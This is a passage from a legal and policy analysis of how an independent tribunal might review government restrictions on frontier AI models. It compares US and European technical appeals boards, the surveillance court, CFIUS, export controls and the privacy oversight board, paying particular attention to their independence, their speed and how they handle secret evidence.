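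A law that gave the office's findings automatic effect, for example by banning any model the office rated as dangerous, would raise the problem in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). Under a 1985 law, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, calculated how much federal spending had to fall, and the President had to carry out the cuts. The Supreme Court struck the arrangement down because Congress could remove the Comptroller, and an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the law. If instead nobody could remove the AI office's members without cause, the automatic ban would fail under *Slaughter*.

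Getting access to models would be harder than publishing results. Developers might cooperate, as Anthropic did when CAISI tested its new filter, but a company with something to hide could refuse. Congressional committees can subpoena information they need to write laws, and an office working for them could ask them to do so. But a permanent duty to hand over every model before release would look more like regulating private companies than helping Congress legislate. Congress could impose that duty by statute and have the Justice Department enforce it, but a President could then let a favoured developer ignore it.

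An office protected from the President could still be shut down by Congress. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science, with a governing board of senators and representatives divided equally between the parties. It stopped funding the office in 1995, soon after Republicans won both houses. Funding an AI office for several years at a time would make it harder to close this way, though a later Congress could still change the law.

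Congress could also charter a private testing institute and leave it to run itself. In *Slaughter*, Roberts mentioned the Boy Scouts, Georgetown University and a society of florists as examples of bodies that Congress has chartered without necessarily giving them executive power. The institute's leaders would be very safe from removal, but they would have no legal authority over developers.

### What a published finding could achieve

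In the Fable 5 dispute, as Wilf-Townsend describes it, the public had to choose between the government's undisclosed evidence and the company's self-interested reply. A verifier with the Amazon report and access to the models could have repeated the test on Fable 5 and its weaker rivals within days. If the results had matched Anthropic's, Lutnick could still have kept the order, but he would have had to defend it against an expert report he didn't control. If Fable 5 had proved unusually dangerous, Anthropic would have lost its best argument.

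The finding would help most if someone with power had to respond to it. Congress could require the Commerce Secretary to answer a contrary finding in writing within, say, a week. A developer challenging a restriction could present the finding to a judge, who would otherwise have little to weigh against officials' sworn opinions. States could act on it, as Freedman suggests. A developer that released a model despite a warning would have a harder time persuading a jury that the harm was unforeseeable.

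The Gujarat experiment didn't test whether honest information is enough by itself, though its results are sometimes used to argue that it is. The auditors sent their reports to a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and that often punished violations. Duflo and colleagues think plants reduced pollution because they expected the regulator to get more reliable reports. An AI verifier might have much less effect if it reported to officials who lacked the power or the will to act.

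Findings are also more useful for correcting a bad restriction than a bad release. Officials or a judge can lift an unjustified restriction once they accept the evidence, but nobody can recall published model weights. Any system based on findings would therefore have to complete its tests before release, and someone would still need the power to order restrictions.

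## How do existing technical boards decide scientific disputes?

Government boards already rule on whether a reactor is safe to license, whether an invention was obvious and whether a chemical needs more testing. Five American boards and one European board are similar enough to compare. Most of the recent trouble at the American boards has come from officials who can leave seats empty, choose which cases a board hears or rewrite its procedures, and little has come from how the boards handle the science.

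### Reactor licensing boards

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. People with a sufficient stake in an application, such as a plant's neighbours, can ask for a hearing, which an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board usually conducts. By law a board has three members, one experienced in running legal proceedings and two with technical or other relevant qualifications. The NRC draws members from a standing panel of lawyers, nuclear physicists, engineers, chemists, environmentalists and economists. The scientists on a board therefore vote on the outcome rather than only advising a judge.

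A challenger must begin with a "contention", a specific disagreement with the application that has some factual or expert support. If the board admits the contention, the parties exchange documents and file written testimony. In most cases the board members question the witnesses themselves, using questions the parties suggest. The board then issues and explains its decision, which takes effect immediately unless someone obtains a delay. The loser can ask the NRC's commissioners, and then a federal appeals court, to overturn it.

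The NRC's boards have a small workload. The NRC expects about 15 proceedings a year to attract hearing requests, with boards granting about 60% of them and about a third reaching a hearing on the evidence (Gayed 2026, *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*). Frontier AI might produce a similar number of disputes.

Slowness has been the boards' main weakness. The NRC's old model schedule allowed about nine months for the evidence stage alone, and cases usually overran it, partly because hearings waited for the agency's staff to finish its technical review. On 30 October 2026 the NRC adopted new rules under which a hearing starts soon after a board admits a contention. Boards now aim to finish within 262 days of the hearing notice in the most complex cases, 217 days for most licence renewals and amendments, and 147 to 162 days in the simplest cases. The rules apply to hearings announced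 since 3 December, so no case has yet finished under them.

Some of that speed comes from changes that put challengers at a disadvantage. Gayed notes that NRC staff no longer have to compile a hearing file, parties generally needn't disclose internal text messages, and oral hearings are no longer the default. But the NRC dropped a proposal to make challengers submit more of their evidence at the outset, and it didn't make the standard for admitting a contention stricter. Even the shortest track takes about eight times as long as the June order against Fable 5 lasted.

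The boards have kept more of their independence from the commissioners than the commissioners have kept from the President. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. In June he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. Hanson was the first commissioner any President had fired since the NRC was created in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) quotes the White House's explanation that organisations do better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

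*Slaughter* makes a successful challenge to such a dismissal very unlikely. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) quotes a Harvard specialist who cautions that the ruling didn't expressly strike down the removal protection at FERC, the federal energy regulator. It didn't expressly strike down the NRC's either, but it is hard to see what argument would save either protection. In its March 2026 proposal for the new hearing rules, *NRC's Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings (2026)*, the commission nevertheless kept the boards in charge of contested cases, citing their independence and their legal and technical expertise.

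The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress set up to advise the commissioners, has long reviewed reactor applications. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reprints the NRC's November announcement that the committee would concentrate on novel designs and issues significant to safety. This may be a sensible use of scarce experts, but it also means that the agency has narrowed the work of the committee that advises it. Congress could prevent this for an AI committee by fixing its remit in the statute.

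### The Patent Trial and Appeal Board

The Commerce Secretary appoints patent judges, who work for the department's Patent and Trademark Office. By law they must have both "competent legal knowledge and scientific ability", and most hold a degree in science or engineering. Most of the board's trials are inter partes reviews, in which a challenger asks the board to cancel an issued patent, arguing that earlier patents or publications disclosed the invention or made it obvious.

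The office's Director first decides whether to "institute" a review, which requires a reasonable likelihood that the challenger will defeat at least part of the patent. If the Director does, three judges read the experts' written testimony and the transcripts of their cross-examination, hear oral argument and publish a decision. They have one year, which the Director can extend by up to six months. The Federal Circuit reviews their decisions, but challengers can't appeal a refusal to institute.

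For years, Directors of the patent office let the board's judges decide whether to take up a case. In March 2025 the acting Director, Coke Morgan Stewart, began deciding herself whether to refuse cases for reasons unrelated to their merits. Her successor, John Squires, took over the whole decision in October. According to RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion*, the office took up 68% of requests in the first quarter of 2025 and 23% in the third. *The Thaw Begins?* (Crouch, 2026) found a partial recovery to between 35% and 55% around the turn of the year, compared with a historical average of about 67%.

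Squires can refuse a review on broad grounds. Morgan Lewis' *From Stewart to Squires* (2026) lists economic, public health and national security interests among the issues parties may raise, along with the patent owner's "settled expectations". Squires announces most results in summary notices. Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Designates as Precedential or Informative Fifteen AIA Decisions* criticises these notices for telling the public nothing, though the office has since marked 15 decisions as guidance. *Squires' Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty At PTAB* (Kass, 2026) counts 24 reviews that Squires first approved and later decided he should have refused.

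Squires has a reasonable defence. The USPTO (2026) notes that the statute lets the Director decide whether to institute a review, and the office says central control makes these decisions more consistent. The office also wanted to free judges to hear appeals from inventors whose applications it had rejected. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026) reports that the wait for those appeals fell from 28 months in May 2025 to just over nine in April 2026. Challengers still filed 345 petitions in the seven months through April, 65% of them about electrical and computer technology, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026).

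An official can change a board's results without firing a judge or telling one how to vote, by controlling which cases reach the judges or by choosing the judges who hear them. Justice Gorsuch complained in his *Oil States* dissent that a Patent Office Director who disliked a panel's ruling could add judges to the panel and order a rehearing. After *Arthrex*, the Director can also overrule the panel.

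An AI tribunal would need protection from both methods. Congress could give every developer under a restriction a right to a hearing and require that panel members be assigned at random. If the Commerce Secretary could refuse a hearing on national security grounds without giving reasons, the Secretary would probably do so in the cases that matter most.

### The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission

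Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission in 1970 as a separate body to hear employers' objections to the Labor Department's safety citations. Its three commissioners serve six-year terms and can be removed only for cause. The commission has the longest record of any US body built for split enforcement, in which one agency enforces the rules and another decides disputes over them.

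An administrative law judge holds a hearing and writes a decision. According to Mondaq, any commissioner then has 30 days to call the case up for review. If none does, the decision becomes final, and the losing party has 60 days to appeal to a federal appeals court. The judges and commissioners are mostly lawyers, so they depend on the parties' expert witnesses for the science.

*Martin v. OSHRC* (1991) shows how split enforcement divides work between the Labor Department and the commission. The department found that CF&I Steel had given 28 employees loose-fitting respirators, which exposed some of them to illegal levels of cancer-causing coke-oven fumes. The commission didn't dispute those facts. It threw out the citation because it thought the department had cited the wrong rule, one that covered an employer's respirator programme rather than respirator fit.

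Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, told courts to defer to the Labor Secretary's reading of the rules because the Secretary writes them and sees many more workplaces than the commission does, since most citations never reach it. The commission's job was to find facts and apply the law as a neutral judge, and Congress hadn't given it the power to make policy. The Secretary still had to prove the case, and the commission could reject a citation if the evidence was weak or the Secretary's reading was unreasonable.

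However, the commission needs two members to act, and it can't reject anything without them. It had only one from April 2019 until January 2020, and lost its quorum again in 2023. The last commissioner's term ended in April 2025. National Law Review's *Jonathan Snare Confirmed to OSHRC* (2025) reports that the Senate confirmed one new member that October, which still left the commission without a quorum. OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for May 2026* (2026) lists 36 pending cases, with none added and none decided that month.

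The quorum lapsed without any firing because presidents and senators didn't fill seats as terms ended. Employers with pending appeals benefit because they don't have to pay fines or make safety changes while they wait, according to Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker-safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025). But judges still hear cases, and their decisions automatically become final unless a commissioner intervenes, which limits the damage.

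Requiring members to be experts can make vacancies harder to fill. In May 2026 the administration fired Moshe Marvit, a member of the sister commission for mine safety, and two other members' terms were due to expire in August. Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) reports that lawyers expected the commission to lose its quorum, partly because its members must be experts in mine safety and the White House hadn't named any replacements. A statute that reserved seats on an AI tribunal for people who had built large models would run the same risk.

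### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has two jobs with very different legal effects. One is to investigate accidents and recommend changes that nobody has to adopt. After an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB made 50 recommendations. Six months later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that many of the serious safety gaps remained, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

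The NTSB also hears appeals from pilots and mechanics when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends or revokes their certificates. The NTSB is independent of the FAA's parent department, so this is also split enforcement. An administrative law judge holds a trial without a jury, and either side can appeal to the five-member board. The NTSB isn't bound by the FAA's findings of fact. A pilot who loses can then go to federal court.

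In routine cases, pilots who appeal within 20 days keep their certificates until the decision, as the NTSB's *How to file an Appeal* explains. In an emergency, the FAA can ground a pilot immediately. By statute, the pilot then has 48 hours to dispute that there is an emergency, and the NTSB must rule on that question within five days. If it finds no emergency, the pilot can fly during the appeal. The statute also requires the NTSB to decide the whole appeal within 60 days.

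The aviation timetable is the most useful of the six boards' timetables for a case like Fable 5. Under its deadlines, Anthropic would have had a ruling on the claimed emergency within about a week, 11 days before Commerce lifted the controls. An early ruling in an AI case would need to consider some evidence to be useful, because the main dispute in June was about what the bypass let an attacker do.

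Where Congress sets no such deadline, the NTSB can be slow. *Hurry Up and Wait*, by the pilots' association AOPA, describes significant delays when cases reach the full board. The NTSB's *Office of Administrative Law Judges* lists only three hearing judges in post and one vacancy.

The National Transportation Safety Board's five members serve five-year terms. No more than three may come from one party, and at least three must have technical expertise in fields such as accident reconstruction. The statute gives them for-cause protection, but Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. Since the board can decide whether a pilot may work, the government has a strong argument that it uses executive power, although accident investigation alone might fit what remains of *Humphrey's*.

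### The EPA's Environmental Appeals Board

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created its appeals board by regulation in 1992. Companies and local residents use it to challenge federal pollution permits, and companies also use it to challenge fines. Three judges usually hear a case and decide by majority vote. The EPA describes the board as independent of everyone in the agency outside the Administrator's immediate office. The board reports to that office and has only the authority the Administrator has delegated to it.

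EPA can easily redesign its Environmental Appeals Board because it can do so by rule, without a vote in Congress. In August 2020, EPA's *Streamlining Procedures for Permit Appeals* (2020) narrowed the board's review of permits, gave its judges 12-year terms and let the Administrator impose legal interpretations on it. Ten months later, under a new President, EPA's *Revisions to the Permit Appeals Process* (2021) reversed changes to the board's organisation and function.

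The board's judges are career lawyers who aren't required to have scientific qualifications. They usually accept the permit writers' judgment on technical questions if it is adequately explained and supported in the record. Judges who can't redo a calculation can still notice that an agency never answered a serious criticism of it. The board posts its orders and opens its oral arguments to the public, and losing parties can generally go to federal court.

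*Slaughter* changes little for the board, because the President could already fire the Administrator, who could take back the board's powers. The board depends on Administrators finding an impartial appeals process useful. That arrangement has lasted for more than 30 years, but the board has mostly handled disputes that Presidents don't follow. A Commerce Department board created the same way could start work within months, but would be weakest in a prominent dispute with a developer the White House disliked.

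### The European Chemicals Agency's Board of Appeal

Under the EU's main chemicals law, companies must supply safety data on the substances they make or import, and the European Chemicals Agency can demand more tests. A company that thinks a demand is unjustified can appeal to a board inside the agency, and the demand is suspended until the board decides. Two legally qualified members and one technically qualified member normally hear the appeal. The agency's Management Board appoints them to five-year terms, and the European Commission can remove them during a term only on serious grounds and after consulting the Management Board.

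Full-time members have alternates who step in if a member has a conflict of interest or is unavailable (CHEManager, 2013). The board can also call on additional members when it has too many cases. An American tribunal could use alternates to keep working during a vacancy, provided the Senate had confirmed them in advance where the law required it.

The most useful lesson from ECHA's Board of Appeal is about how closely experts should review other experts' work. In two September 2019 judgments, which the *Annual report from the Chair of the Board of Appeal* (2020) calls landmarks, the EU's General Court held that the board must look for more than obvious mistakes because its members have the scientific knowledge to do so. The board doesn't have to assess the substance from scratch, only to examine whether the company's arguments reveal an error in the agency's reasoning. The General Court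 itself reviews scientific judgments less closely than the board does.

The Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) had made more than 100 decisions by 2018, according to ECHA's *Annual report from the Chairman of the Board of Appeal* (2018). On 7 May 2026, after at least 16 months, it decided a 2024 case in which the chemical company LANXESS objected to a test for harm to the developing brain. LANXESS won on a point of law. Freyr's *European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) Board of Appeal Upholds Appeal* reports that the provision ECHA had cited didn't authorise it to require that information.

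### The six boards compared

| Board | Independence | Technical competence | Transparency | Judicial review | Workload and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licensing boards | Commissioners can overturn rulings, and the President can probably fire commissioners at will | Lawyers and scientists vote together | Public decisions with reasons, less disclosure between parties since December 2026 | Federal appeals courts | About 15 hearing requests a year, targets of 147 to 262 days |
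| Patent Trial and Appeal Board | Director chooses cases and can overrule judges | Judges need legal and scientific ability | Reasoned final decisions, but few reasons for refusing cases | Federal Circuit, except for refusals to hear a case | 345 petitions in seven months, one year after institution |
| Workplace safety commission | Separate from the Labor Department, protection doubtful after *Slaughter* | Mostly lawyers, who rely on expert witnesses | Public hearings and decisions | Federal appeals courts | 36 cases stuck in May 2026 |
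| NTSB, certificate appeals | Separate from the FAA, protection doubtful after *Slaughter* | At least three of five members have technical expertise | Public hearings and decisions | Federal courts | 60 days in emergencies, long delays in some other cases |
| EPA appeals board | Administrator can change or abolish it | Career lawyers | Public arguments and orders | Federal courts, generally | No general statutory deadline |
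| European chemicals board | Five-year terms, removal only on serious grounds | Two legal members and one technical | Published decisions | EU General Court | Over 100 decisions by 2018, at least 16 months in a recent case |

### What would carry over to model evaluations?

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Reactor boards can compare an application with detailed regulations, and the LANXESS dispute concerned a type of study with an internationally agreed method. Evaluators of frontier models have few agreed methods, and a result can depend on the testers' skill, the tools they gave the model and how many times they tried.

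This makes positive results stronger evidence than negative ones. If a weak model writes a working attack, it is capable of writing that attack, even if people dispute the test. Anthropic's tests of weaker models in June produced evidence of this sort. But if testers fail to get an attack out of a model, they may only have lacked time or ingenuity. The success rate Anthropic gave for its new filter covers attempts at one known technique, so it is little guide to techniques nobody has thought of. A tribunal should give a successful demonstration much more weight than a failed one.

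Scientists with votes would be valuable in this kind of dispute, since they could ask why a tester stopped after 50 attempts. Drawing them from a standing panel, as the NRC does, would be better than giving them long fixed appointments, because they could serve on one case at a time and keep working in the field. The NRC's requirement that parties raise specific contentions also suits AI. A developer would have to claim, for example, that the government's testers used tools no real attacker would have, and offer some support for that claim.

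An AI tribunal could go further than these boards usually do by ordering new tests during the case, since many model evaluations are quick to repeat. If both sides agreed on the method before anyone saw the results, the loser would find it harder to blame the method. The tribunal would need the right to test the exact version of the model in dispute.

Members should then check the official's evaluation for real errors, as the European board does, without repeating the whole assessment. But competent evaluators may disagree even when neither has made an error. In that case, the burden of proof decides the result, so Congress should say who bears it. Congress could, for example, let a short emergency restriction stand on a reasonable but disputed test and require stronger evidence to extend it.

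Precedent needs more care in an AI tribunal than in patent law. A ruling on what the statute means can bind later panels, but a finding that a test is reliable may be wrong within a year. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's use of a single analysis of severe accidents for many licence renewals (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*). An AI tribunal could similarly settle recurring questions about a test once, as long as the findings expired or any party could reopen them with new evidence.

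Under *Martin*, the Secretary's reading of a rule could settle a case before the scientists on the panel had anything to decide. Suppose the Secretary's rule covered any model that "can carry out" a certain attack, and testers succeeded in three attempts out of 1,000. Whether that counts is a question about what the rule means, so the Secretary's answer could decide the case. The scientists would have a question of fact to decide only if the rule stated the success rate, the number of attempts and the tools allowed.

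## How do existing bodies decide on secret national-security evidence?

Scientists who vote on a tribunal are of little use if they cannot see the evidence. Reactor and patent boards work mostly from documents that both sides have read. In a dispute over a frontier model, some evidence may have to stay secret, and how much difficulty this causes depends on why it is secret.

Officials may have classified the evidence, for instance because it would reveal how an intelligence agency learned that foreign hackers were using the model. The developer then has to respond to evidence it can't read. A working jailbreak is dangerous to publish, but the developer needs the details to fix the flaw, so a tribunal only has to keep them from the public. With trade secrets, the developer is the one who wants secrecy, because it may have to show the tribunal how its filter works and won't want rivals to find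 out.

The June dispute over Fable 5 seems to have been mainly about a jailbreak, which Anthropic could examine and test. A later case could easily involve classified material, since the administration has already classified the threshold that makes a model "covered".

### The surveillance court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to approve wiretaps and searches aimed at foreign powers and their agents. The Chief Justice picks 11 sitting district judges, who serve single seven-year terms on the court and keep their life tenure. The government usually has to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the judges review these applications *ex parte*, hearing only from the government.

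In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve surveillance before applying to the court, but must apply within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance has to stop and officials generally can't use what they collected.

The yearly figures only partly support critics' longstanding claim that the court is a rubber stamp. The table covers applications for electronic surveillance and physical searches. The 2024 figures come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, and the Justice Department (2026) reported the office's figures for 2025.

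| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed applications | 308 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
| Changed | 64 | 82 |
| Refused in part | 15 | 15 |
| Refused in full | 0 | 3 |

One of the 2024 applications was still pending at the end of the year. The share of applications that judges changed rose from about 21% to 32%. Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies* quotes James Boasberg, a former judge of the court, as saying that judges required changes to about 20% of applications, which is close to the lower figure.

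The government must send the judges a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision, and it often revises or withdraws the draft when they object. Counting only final applications therefore makes the court look much more lenient, since judges changed just eight of the 250 that involved electronic surveillance in 2025. Counting drafts is fairer, but it doesn't prove that the judges are strict, because the office also counts small changes, such as shortening an order or adding a reporting requirement.

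The figures also don't account for information the judges never received. In 2016 and 2017 the judges approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. Because nobody argued against them in court, the judges had little chance of noticing what the FBI had left out.

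Since 2015, the surveillance court has had to appoint an outside adviser with access to classified material when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. In 2024, it and its appeals court made seven such appointments, involving five people. Most applications raise no new legal question, so an adviser probably wouldn't have caught the errors about Page.

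In 2024 Congress also required an adviser in the yearly reviews of Section 702, unless the court finds that one would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. That programme, whose legal basis lapsed on 12 June 2026, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each target. Judges must rule within 60 days of the submission or of the adviser's appointment, whichever comes first, unless they find extraordinary circumstances. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes a case from 2025 in which advisers warned that a new category of collection, aimed at drug trafficking, would expose more information about Americans when the National Security Agency helped to vet travellers. The court took up the point, and the government restricted how it shared that information.

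Companies can also oppose the government in this court. Yahoo challenged an order to assist with surveillance and lost on appeal in 2008. The public version of the appeal ruling, released in January 2009, left out the company's name.

Congress requires the executive branch to review the court's significant rulings for publication. If a ruling has to stay secret, the U.S. Code requires the Attorney General to publish a statement describing any important legal interpretation it contains, as far as security allows. The Congressional Research Service notes that redacted rulings often come out several months after the judges issue them.

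The judges don't control when their rulings are released. In April 2026 the two leading members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for a March ruling to be released within 15 days, but by 22 June the Congressional Research Service had found no sign of its release. Some congressional leaders are allowed to attend the court's hearings or send staff, but Justice Department rules forbid the staff to take notes.

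### The Committee on Foreign Investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the other voting members include the heads of the Defense, State, Commerce and Justice departments. The President can dismiss all of them. The director of national intelligence assesses the threat from each buyer, and the departments supply technical experts.

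The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If the case goes to the President, he has 15 days to decide. The process can therefore take 120 days, although companies often withdraw and refile, which restarts it. Officials must keep the companies' filings confidential.

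Most cases before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) end in approval, sometimes with conditions that the companies accept. Only the President can block a deal. He needs credible evidence that the foreign buyer might threaten national security, and must find that other laws don't protect the country adequately. Congress has barred courts from reviewing those findings.

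The sale of US Steel to Japan's Nippon Steel shows how much depends on who is President. In December 2024 the committee told President Joe Biden that its members couldn't agree. Biden blocked the deal on 3 January 2025, and the companies sued, alleging that he had acted for political reasons. Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the purchase in June, on conditions that included a special share for the government.

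The federal appeals court in Washington recognised in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that companies do have some procedural rights. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in 2012, near airspace the Navy used for training. The committee told Ralls to stop building, and President Barack Obama then ordered it to sell. Officials had met the company and taken its written answers but never told it what evidence worried them.

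In Ralls v. CFIUS, the D.C. Circuit held that the ban on reviewing the President's findings didn't stop it from deciding whether he had used a fair procedure. Because the order took away Ralls's property, due process entitled the company to notice, a chance to reply, and access to "the unclassified evidence on which the official actor relied", but not to classified evidence. The ruling came 21 months after Obama's order, and the parties settled in 2015. No court set the order aside. The same right would be much more useful to the developer of a frontier model if it applied within a week of an order.

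### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Secretary require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad, or gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. One provision covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and allows the Secretary to impose interim controls by telling a single company that it needs a licence. Secretary Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic imposed this kind of control.

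Congress exempted nearly all of this work from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Commerce doesn't have to invite comments or hold a hearing. A company can't use the Act to challenge a decision in court as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. The Act's ban on private contacts, which environmental groups used against the "God Squad" in Oregon, doesn't apply either, so it wouldn't stop a chief executive from privately lobbying officials about a competitor's model. Because the letters are private, the public may never learn what a company gave up to get one lifted. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly demand control over a model's answers as a condition of release.

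A restricted company can still argue that Commerce went beyond its statutory powers. The textile maker Esquel tried this after Commerce put one of its Chinese subsidiaries on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), the appeals court in Washington considered the claim but refused to suspend the listing, because Esquel hadn't shown a clear violation of the statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass" and said it rarely succeeds.

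Anthropic might have had a better argument than Esquel. The statute requires several departments to identify an emerging technology together, after a period for public comment, before the Secretary uses the provision on such technologies. Kessler told Congress that no other department had reviewed the June letter. Commerce could reply that it had asked for comments on artificial intelligence as a category in 2018, or that the letter also relied on a separate Commerce regulation about foreign military intelligence. No court decided the point while the controls were in force.

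A developer could also still bring constitutional claims. It could rely on *Ralls* to demand the unclassified evidence, though the government would answer that nobody has a vested right to export. That answer is weaker when an order also takes the product away from customers in the United States. The developer could also bring a free-speech claim. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor who wanted to post encryption programs online challenged export rules, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is much less certain that this protection extends to a model's weights or to paid access.

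The remedies inside Commerce are weak. The company can apply for a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments can then take part, and the government is supposed to decide, or send the dispute to the President, within 90 days. Commerce's regulations also give companies 45 days to appeal many decisions to the under secretary who runs the export bureau. In June that was Kessler, who works for Lutnick.

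A company gets a hearing before an administrative law judge only if Commerce accuses it of breaking the rules and seeks a civil penalty. The company could then argue that giving someone access to a model isn't an export. But a wilful violation is also a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, so no sensible developer would violate the order to get a hearing.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect Americans' rights. Congress created it after the commission on the September 2001 attacks recommended such a body. It has five seats with six-year terms, no more than three members may belong to the same party, and three make a quorum. Members can read classified files, but they can only report and advise.

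A report based on secret evidence can be enough to change policy. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. Outsiders couldn't have reached that finding, because they couldn't see the cases officials cited in the programme's defence.

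The board lost its quorum in January 2025. According to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025), the White House emailed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days, and dismissed them when they didn't. A third Democrat also lost her seat. The only remaining member, Beth Williams, is a Republican who served in Trump's first administration.

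LeBlanc and Felten sued, although Congress had never written removal protection into the board's statute. A district judge ruled for them in May 2025. According to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), the judge thought at-will removal conflicted with the design of a nonpartisan expert board.

In July the appeals court suspended the ruling. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) gives two reasons for thinking the government would win. Congress must use very clear language to limit the President's removal power, and courts have inferred a limit only for bodies that decide cases, such as the War Claims Commission in *Wiener*. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reports that the court then delayed the argument until the Supreme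 Court had decided *Slaughter*. The case was still open in mid-November 2026, when James (2026) urged the court to protect the board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

*Slaughter* still lets Congress protect officials who use no executive power, but that may not cover the privacy board, which sits in the executive branch and advises the President as well as Congress. The judges could also rule for the government because the board's statute is silent on removal protection, without deciding whether Congress could have protected the members. An AI statute should therefore state any removal protection expressly, even for a tribunal that decides cases and might otherwise be protected under *Wiener*.

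In April 2026 the board's staff published a report on Section 702 under a policy the full board had adopted in 2024 for working without a quorum. They praised the programme and found that recent reforms were working. FBI searches for Americans' information had fallen by about 87%, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. The staff took this partly as a good sign and partly as a warning that agents had become too cautious. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called it "a BethCLOB report" rather than a real one.

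The staff's findings may be sound, since the Justice Department's inspector general had also concluded that widespread improper searches seemed to have ended. But only the White House, the agencies and Congress received the classified version, so most readers have to judge the report partly by who endorsed it.

### Ways to test secret evidence

The best protection for a restricted company is a lawyer with a security clearance. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay have read classified evidence in a secure facility, on condition that they don't discuss it with their clients. That condition would be a serious handicap in an AI case because the developer's engineers are most likely to spot a flawed test, so a tribunal would need to let a few of them obtain clearances too. For trade secrets, a protective order like those in the Court of International Trade would usually be enough.

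Security clearances give the President another means of control. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board couldn't review the substance of a decision to deny one. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at Perkins Coie, a firm that had worked for Hillary Clinton's campaign. A federal judge struck down the order in May. Life-tenured judges need no clearance to see evidence in their cases, but scientists on a tribunal probably would, and a President who couldn't fire them might try to revoke their access instead. Congress could require members to obtain clearance before they take office and guarantee their access until they leave, though a President might challenge that guarantee.

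Officials can summarise a document that the developer isn't allowed to see. In criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge accept a summary only if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as disclosure would. If prosecutors can't meet that standard and still refuse to disclose the evidence, the judge can dismiss the charge. An AI statute could similarly let an emergency restriction expire if officials provide neither the evidence nor an adequate summary.

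A judge can also inspect evidence privately. Since 2018 the government has been able to show classified material to the appeals court in disputes over foreign investment without showing it to the company. The judge can then catch a weak or exaggerated document, but has nobody to point out what is missing. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, without considering the secret evidence the government had submitted. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had not considered it, because secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns.

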